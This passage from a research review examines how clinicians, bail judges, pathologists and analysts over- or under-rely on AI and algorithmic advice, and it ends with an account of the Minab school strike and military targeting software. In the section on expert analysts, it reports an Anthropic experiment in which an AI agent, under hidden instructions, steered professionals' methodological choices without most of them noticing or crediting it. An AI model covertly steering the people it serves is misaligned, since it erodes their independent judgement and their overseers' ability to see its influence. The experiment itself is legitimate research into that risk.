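The trainees followed every wrong suggestion, but they faced only four. The trained clinicians resisted wrong suggestions better but did poorly when ADIS was right, perhaps because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Confidence was no lower when ADIS was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31), so a colleague could not have used these clinicians' confidence to find their errors. ADIS only labels existing text, so fluent writing can't be the only thing that makes people more confident.

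People also misjudge how well they have done with a chatbot's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether courses like the one in Qazi's trial reduce overconfidence before relying on them for that purpose.

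An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found similar overconfidence when people judged whether claims were true using retrieved passages, a model's explanations, or both. Even when they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 out of 1. Retrieved passages made them more confident than the model's explanations did, which is further evidence that fluent AI prose is not the only cause of overconfidence.

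Doctors can also become overconfident when an AI agrees with them. AHRQ warns that clinicians may look less closely at an output that supports what they already suspect, and what a doctor tells a language model can steer it toward that suspicion. Bihorac describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which some physicians gave the AI their list of three possible diagnoses and others let it answer first. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given the list and 3% when it had not. A doctor who has shared a suspected diagnosis may mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion.

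### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In most of these experiments, participants never learned which answers were wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether overconfidence fades once doctors see what happens to their patients. Their two online experiments had a total of 223 participants, who said they were practising doctors.

Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels had no effect on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the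 drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. A doctor who looked only at who recovered would think the AI was right, but more of the first group recovered because more of them had received the drug. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were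 the same in both groups.

Doctors in the second experiment saw plenty of evidence against the drug. The average doctor left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. Yet the doctors rated the drug at 47 out of 100 for that group. The AI had little to do with this part of the mistake, since people often credit a treatment when most patients get better. The labels account for the further gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

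One could object that the doctors were right to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that this could explain the treatment decisions, but answer that the doctors rated effectiveness after seeing 60 outcomes, so their ratings should have reflected those outcomes. That is a fair reply, though real doctors would also know the patients' histories and would rarely see results so quickly.

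The classification itself may have mattered more than the fact that it came from an AI, so a wrong one from a senior colleague might have done as much harm. An earlier version of the experiment, which tested members of the public and didn't explicitly mention AI, produced the same pattern. In the first experiment with doctors, neither their attitudes to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how they treated patients.

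Clinicians continued to accept wrong AI advice even when they were told after each decision whether it had been correct. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong, and gained or lost points after each decision. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about 16% of the correct ones.

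They did report trusting the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. That average difference could come mainly from the half they rejected, so it doesn't show how often someone doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway. Their trust fell only slightly over the 21 cases, although the AI was wrong more often than right.

### Experts who did not mention the AI

Many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer, and a person making one can be too sure that the judgement was their own. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial of this by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The 50 participants were professional analysts, not doctors, but like the doctors they received advice from an AI and made the final decision themselves.

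In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked each analyst to work with an AI coding agent on data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advisory programme. This required four decisions about method. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. According to the German site KIberblick (*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

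The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other one. Which final recommendation the agent favoured had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant.

Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The other 85% may still have known that it influenced them, since most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and a person convinced by a good argument may repeat it without saying where it came from. But anyone checking the work by reading those justifications would rarely have learned that an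 AI had shaped it.

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst could reasonably accept the agent's help and still fail to notice how many of the open questions it had settled.

The 86% comes from a single task in which the agent was instructed to push for one side, so it is a poor guide to how often experts defer in ordinary work. An agent can also favor one option without such instructions. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) reports that the unmodified agent chose the same combination of methods in 91% of 123 runs. If doctors' language models are as consistent, having a second doctor check a diagnosis would offer less protection whenever both doctors had consulted the same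 model.

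## Judges who overrule a risk score

In the mammography and diagnosis experiments, most of the harm came from accepting wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice, known as under-reliance, can do as much harm. Some of the best evidence on under-reliance comes from American bail courts, where judges often overrule a computed risk score.

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, demand cash bail or order detention. Defendants who can't pay their bail stay in jail. A pretrial risk score predicts how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate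 the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

Such scores are far simpler than the AI systems in the earlier cases. Unlike a diagnosis, a score can't be right or wrong about one defendant, since someone with a 20% risk may or may not be arrested again. It therefore takes many cases to tell whether a judge was right to overrule the score.

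### Comparing judges with the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention in the riskiest 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, counting people who didn't pay their bail as detained. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

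A judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 85 who had the lowest risk scores.

But the judge had detained some of those 85, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) traces it to the fact that the data come from the same decision system that researchers hope to improve. Angelova and colleagues dealt with it in three steps:

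1. The judges worked in rotating shifts, which gave each of them a nearly random share of the defendants arrested at a given time. Differences between their results therefore reflect the judges and not the defendants.
2. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how many defendants in the group would have got into trouble if judges had released them all.
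3. They repeated this for other scores, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, without releasing any more people. Most judges working with the algorithm therefore failed the first test of success, being more accurate than the algorithm alone.

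Angelova and colleagues also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If that is right, the defendants the judges jailed were safer on average than those they released. This result is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, because the 1.2-point gap is barely larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, and the standard error of the 69% figure is 14 points.

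The law in this city allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have cared more about violence than about missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a group more likely to beat it and a group very likely to trail it. Misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's in the better group and 3.5 points higher in the weaker group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and had similar experience and political affiliations. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former police officers 25 percentage points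 less likely to be in the better group.

The weaker and better judges differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Among defendants with the same score, the weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial officers, which did predict it well. They also relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

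Vivid events also affected the weaker judges more. After weaker judges heard a case in which a defendant already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not change significantly after such cases.

Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the weaker judges' decisions from the same facts the algorithm used, to see how much these judges lost by trusting their own information. The model reproduced the judges' habits but not their case-by-case departures from them. Its decisions led to a misconduct rate only 0.7 percentage points above the algorithm's, compared with 3.5 points for the judges' decisions. Most of the excess misconduct therefore came from cases in which the judges departed from their usual pattern, presumably because something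 about the defendant seemed important. This looks like overconfidence in their own judgement, although nobody measured how confident they were.

### Two randomised trials

The mid-Atlantic judges always saw the score, so the study can't show how they would have decided without it. Kosuke Imai of Harvard and his colleagues tested this in a series of trials that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues report figures for 9,855 cases in Utah.

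| Share of all cases | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score favoured release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Score did not favour release, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both Wisconsin and Utah, seeing the score reduced judges' disagreement with it by only about six points. The Wisconsin judges were usually more lenient than the score, while the Utah judges were much harsher. Even when the recommendation was release, the Utah judges set cash bail in 72% of cases if they saw it and 80% if they did not.

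Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score in Dane County did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. They counted two kinds of error: setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and releasing someone who then got into trouble. Randomisation helps with the selective labels problem because both halves of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, even though nobody knows that number. If judges release ten more of these people when they see the score than when they don't, they must also have set needless bail for ten fewer.

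The risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), would have done worse alone than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. Llama 3, an older language model, also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did when the researchers gave it the same facts. The best rule they found for when to show the PSA cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

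The two studies made different comparisons, so these results don't necessarily contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested only whether the judge or the algorithm was better at picking out the riskier defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A score can rank defendants well and still lead to many needless bail orders if its threshold is too strict. The Wisconsin judges may have been right to overrule the PSA so often, whether or not they were better at prediction.

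### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists also fail to get the full benefit of good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, although a radiologist and an AI looking at the same image share much of their evidence.

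Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's scan that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds that this patient has the disease rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%.

| What the AI's prediction is based on | Correct probability | If treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| The same shadow, and it agrees | 31% | 64% |
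| The shadow and everything else in the image, and it finds the disease four times less likely than before | 3% | 10% |

In the first row, the AI adds nothing new, but the radiologist counts the shadow twice and becomes far too confident. In the second row, the AI has already weighed the shadow against stronger evidence, so the radiologist should accept its answer of 3%. If she counts the shadow again, she cancels out the AI's prediction and goes back to 10%. The same mistake therefore makes her overconfident when the AI agrees with her and makes her rely on it too little when it disagrees.

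Bail judges may also count facts twice. The mid-Atlantic algorithm already factored in whether a defendant was on probation or parole, but among defendants with the same score, judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole. This would be justified if the algorithm gave this factor too little weight. But the models of the judges' habits, which included this extra penalty, did slightly worse than the algorithm, so the judges' adjustments to the score probably didn't help overall.

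### Machine mistakes and human blame

People may also reject good advice because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if they would forgive a person for the same mistake. The bail studies do not test this directly. The weaker judges who reacted to a violent crime were responding to a visible failure, but that failure was usually another judge's decision to release someone.

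*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compares how experts treat the same mistake when it comes from an AI and from a person. The researchers asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The mark was always wrong, and the right mark was either 8 or 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were correct. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI.

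When the mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks differed from the right one by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the error was 22% larger with the AI label. The teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI, the opposite of algorithm aversion. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

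Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seemed more competent, but they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, so the reason is unclear. Each teacher marked only one exercise and had no earlier experience with the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how teachers would treat an AI they had already seen fail. The label mattered less than the suggested mark, because teachers in every group corrected only part of the three-point error, as anchoring would predict.

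Judges also have to consider who will take the blame. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may face public anger if that person commits a crime, whereas needless detention attracts little attention. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk did not change. Albright attributes this to the recommendation shielding the judge from some of the blame if things go wrong.

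*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, so making people follow an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

### The case for overruling

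A person may know something important that the score leaves out. The mid-Atlantic study includes a report on a homeless defendant charged with endangering children. The algorithm recommended release with regular check-ins, but a pretrial officer had noted signs of mental illness, a threat to others and an earlier release on similar charges. It would be hard to defend a judge who ignored these notes because the score didn't include them.

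A risk score also leaves out what difference bail would make, because it predicts only what a defendant will do if released. Imai and colleagues distinguish four groups: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those who would reoffend either way, those whom bail would stop from reoffending, and those whom it would push into crime. Bail prevents crime only in the third group, and a high score does not show whether a defendant belongs to it. Judges must also weigh the harm of jailing someone needlessly. In Dane County, the case for preferring the judge's decisions to the PSA's grew stronger as needless bail was given more weight. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if one needless bail order was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrong release.

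A risk score may be faulty. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a tool that condenses hundreds of pieces of data about a family into one risk score, with guidelines that strongly encourage investigation when the score is very high. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of the inputs about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services. The workers could still open the correct records and take them into account, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. If they had seen only the score, they would have been much less likely to notice that it was wrong.

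The bail judges had extra information too, but most of them used it badly. One response would be to let only the better judges overrule the algorithm. Judges' skill seemed to last, since their results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half well (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise). But even with more than three years of data, Angelova and colleagues could not measure most judges precisely enough to identify the best 10% reliably.

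## Pathologists estimating tumour cells against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the first experiment described here that varied how much time people had. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment.

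Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye. They have to judge the number of cells, not the area they cover, which is hard because cell types differ greatly in size. Large tumour cells can fill half an image but make up far less than half of its cells.

The experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, each judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate beside each one. The AI, a real cell-detection program, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It could also put coloured dots on the cells it had detected so the experts could check its work.

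In each round, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown. According to a companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), the team first calculated that entering an estimate takes about seven seconds, then allowed ten because pilot participants found seven too short. The image blurred after three quarters of the time, although the experts could still submit a late answer.

### Smaller errors on average, and some new ones

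| Average error, in percentage points | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The experts made smaller errors with AI (p < 0.01). The time limit added 1.7 points to their average error when they worked alone and 0.5 with AI. The AI may have made up for some of the lost time, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.46). All the experts did the unaided round first, so practice may account for some of their improvement with AI.

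To count the mistakes that the AI caused, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one type of DNA test requires. They called an estimate correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an earlier mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, or 7% of the 560. They abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 estimates each.

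The chance that an expert gave in to wrong advice must have been higher than 7%, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was on the right side of the threshold.

However, some of the 38 reversals may have had little to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates of the same image can vary from one day to the next, and no group judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how often this variation alone changes a verdict. A reversal can even bring an estimate closer to the truth. If the true figure is 27% and a pathologist revises an estimate from 45% to 22%, the error shrinks from 18 points to 5, but the new estimate is on the wrong side of 25%.

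The reversals appeared more severe under time pressure. The experts' final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) concluded in the first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

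The evidence for both parts of that conclusion is weak. The errors in the two groups of 19 varied so widely that the 8.4-point gap is only about 1.35 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The equal number of reversals is also compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

### How far the experts moved toward the AI

Reversals record only whether an expert crossed a line. The weight of advice also captures smaller shifts toward the AI:

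**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist's final answer is 45%. The weight of advice is (45 − 30)/(60 − 30) = 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway from the first estimate to the AI's. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way toward advice, according to earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues.

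The researchers used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the pathologist moved by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. This also gives 0.5 in the example, but it ignores whether the pathologist moved toward the advice or away from it. A pathologist who went from 30% to 20%, away from the AI's 60%, would have a weight of −0.33 on the original measure and 0.2 on the variant. Since the first estimates were two weeks old, some of what looks like reliance on the AI may be ordinary inconsistency.

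The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). If the AI's estimate is 30 points away from the expert's, that rise moves the final answer a little under two points closer to the AI's.

Relying more on the AI when hurried can be sensible. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate is

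**best weight = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (AI's error)²]**

where "error" means the typical size of each one's mistakes. A person who is as accurate as the AI should go halfway. If haste makes their own errors half as large again, the best weight rises to 0.69.

The pathologists' unaided errors were about 13% larger under the time limit. If someone's best weight on the AI's advice was 0.48 without a limit, errors that much larger would raise that weight to 0.54, matching the rise the researchers observed. The exact match is partly luck, because the formula doesn't account for the AI being much better on some images than on others. Still, the calculation shows that greater reliance under time pressure isn't necessarily a mistake.

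Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference could mean that the experts could tell good advice from bad, but an expert who ignored the AI and looked at the image again would produce a similar pattern. A new estimate tends to fall near the truth, and therefore near whichever earlier estimate was more accurate.

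### Experience, confidence and the limits of one study

Experts with more experience relied less on the AI. The researchers divided experience into four levels, from under five years to over 15, and the weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each level. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

Experts who were more confident in an estimate they had made alone relied slightly less on the AI for that image, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale (p = 0.050), but those who were more confident in an estimate made with AI had relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI then follow it more closely. The reverse is just as plausible, since someone who has moved close to the AI's figure may feel more confident because the two agree.

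Each expert worked under all four conditions, which makes the comparisons more precise than if the 28 experts had been split between them. The results suggest that these experts' quick visual estimates ended up slightly closer to the AI's when a countdown was running. They don't show how often pathologists make serious mistakes in a busy laboratory, where time pressure comes from the number of samples waiting rather than a countdown on each one. Pathologists there also know something about the patient, and a wrong estimate can affect treatment.

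### Logic puzzles, unmanned vehicles and fake reviews

Larger experiments with members of the public show stronger effects. For *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules to each one's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people solved these puzzles for 20 minutes. For some of them, a clock showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out.

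| | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Followed poor advice, no clock | Followed poor advice, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | | |
| AI's advice shown at the start | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| AI's advice shown after an own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Participants got half credit for choosing the second-best medicine, and advice recommending that medicine counted as "poor advice". Time pressure made people much more likely to follow poor advice when they saw the advice at the start (p = 0.008). The increase was smaller and less certain when they had to answer before seeing the advice.

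But time pressure lowered scores by only about three points for people with AI, compared with 15 points for people without it. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice at the start took 41 seconds per puzzle, while those who answered before seeing it took 55 seconds and scored about the same. In an emergency, the time saved might justify some more over-reliance.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found no significant rise in over-reliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and those who had worked against the clock kept up the faster pace after it disappeared. The pathologists also switched between timed and untimed images, and some started with the timed ones, so a similar carry-over could have hidden part of the time limit's effect on them.

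Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked people to accept or reject an automated aid's choice of unmanned vehicle for each mission in a series. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, and they caught fewer of the aid's errors. More information about how the aid worked improved their decisions but didn't remove the harm from the shorter limit, and reading that information also takes time.

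In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. In another, they had no time limit but lost money for each mistake.

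The time limit mostly made people's use of the advice worse, though some combinations of pressure and explanation improved it. The harm was clearest when ChatGPT had written a reason for each verdict. Hurried participants then corrected fewer of their own mistakes after right advice and kept fewer of their right answers after wrong advice. Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to rushing, because they took an average of 20 seconds out of the 30 allowed and most had time left.

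### Less time to form a view, or less time to check one

A time limit can leave people less time to form their own view and less time to check the AI's. Separating these two effects makes the results easier to reconcile.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time participants had to give a first answer and the time they had to consider the AI's suggestion before giving a final one. The tasks were solving spatial puzzles and estimating the number of objects. Changing the time for the first answer affected the two tasks differently. Participants who had longer to consider the AI's suggestion were more likely to follow it.

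This seems to contradict the puzzle experiment, in which time pressure increased reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on anchoring. It compares Cao's experiment with one by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start. Those with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong prediction. In both experiments, hurried people stayed close to the first answer, which was the AI's in Rastogi's experiment and their own in Cao's.

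| Experiment | What people had first | What the limit shortened | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop, advice at the start | The AI's answer | The whole decision | Followed poor advice more |
| Rastogi | The AI's answer | The whole decision | Stayed closer to wrong advice |
| Cao, final stage | Their own answer | Time to consider the advice | Followed the AI less |
| Haduong and Smith | Their own answer | The whole decision | Made worse use of both right and wrong advice |
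| Rosbach | The AI's answer, and their own from two weeks earlier | The whole decision | Moved slightly closer to the AI |

Anchoring also fits the pathologists' results. They had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, and had probably forgotten most of them by then. When they judged the images again, the AI's figure was on the screen from the start.

The fake-review experiment fits less well, because participants had committed to an answer and still gave up correct answers more often when hurried. One reason may be that people are usually only 55% accurate at this task, which is close to guessing, so participants had little basis for defending their answer or checking the AI's. A radiologist or pathologist who has formed a judgement from real evidence has more reason to stand by it.

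The two kinds of time shortage also carry different risks. Someone with no time to form a view may do well to rely on an AI that is usually right. Having too little time to check the AI's answer is more dangerous when its accuracy varies from case to case. With enough time, a pathologist could turn on the coloured dots and see that the AI had mistaken other cells for tumour cells. This would be much harder in ten seconds, with the image blurring after seven and a half.

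### Emergency doctors who decided before the advice arrived

Few experiments have tested professionals both with and without a time limit. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 military cadets and officers on simulated drone strikes. The participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had four seconds instead of 15, and also when an AI advised them.

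Mastrianni and colleagues studied 35 clinicians trained in treating severe injuries. All of them worked under a time limit, so the experiment shows how experts use advice in a hurry, but not what effect the limit had. Each clinician listened to reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had 30 seconds more to finish answering. For six of the children, a simulated AI summarised the child's condition on a screen during the report and gave recommendations at the end. A quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

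The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as without any AI. The recommendations can't account for all of that gain, because none appeared until the report ended. When clinicians chose their final answer before then, they were right 64% of the time in cases with the summary and recommendations, compared with 56% in cases without AI. The summary doesn't obviously explain the gain either, since these early answers were right only 55% of the time when clinicians had the summary alone.

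In about a third of the decisions, the clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When they did see one, they seldom changed their answer. They switched in 15 of the 66 cases where their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct, and in two of the 31 where their first answer was right and the recommendation was wrong. Under-reliance was therefore more common than over-reliance for these clinicians, as Cao's results would predict for people who have already made a decision and have little time left.

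Hospitals could show recommendations earlier, before doctors commit to a plan. But Mastrianni and colleagues point out that the AI would then have less information about the patient and make more mistakes. Those mistakes could also do more harm, because doctors who see the AI's answer first have no decision of their own to fall back on.

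## The Minab school strike: checking targets at the speed of a war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials later told reporters anonymously that American records still listed the site as a military facility. Staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence, suggests targets and helps plan attacks. More than 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours.

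In laboratory experiments, people who saw an AI's answer first were more likely to follow bad advice when hurried. Time pressure may have had a similar effect on staff at Central Command, but they may also have trusted the software for other reasons, or made a mistake unrelated to it.

### What the public evidence establishes

ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) recounts that in May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

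A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, adds that the mission ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the neighbouring base. If so, the missiles worked as planned and the mistake was the choice of target. The mission also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The White House and State Department rejected the mission's report. American officials never answered its requests for information, so it had no account from them of how they chose the school.

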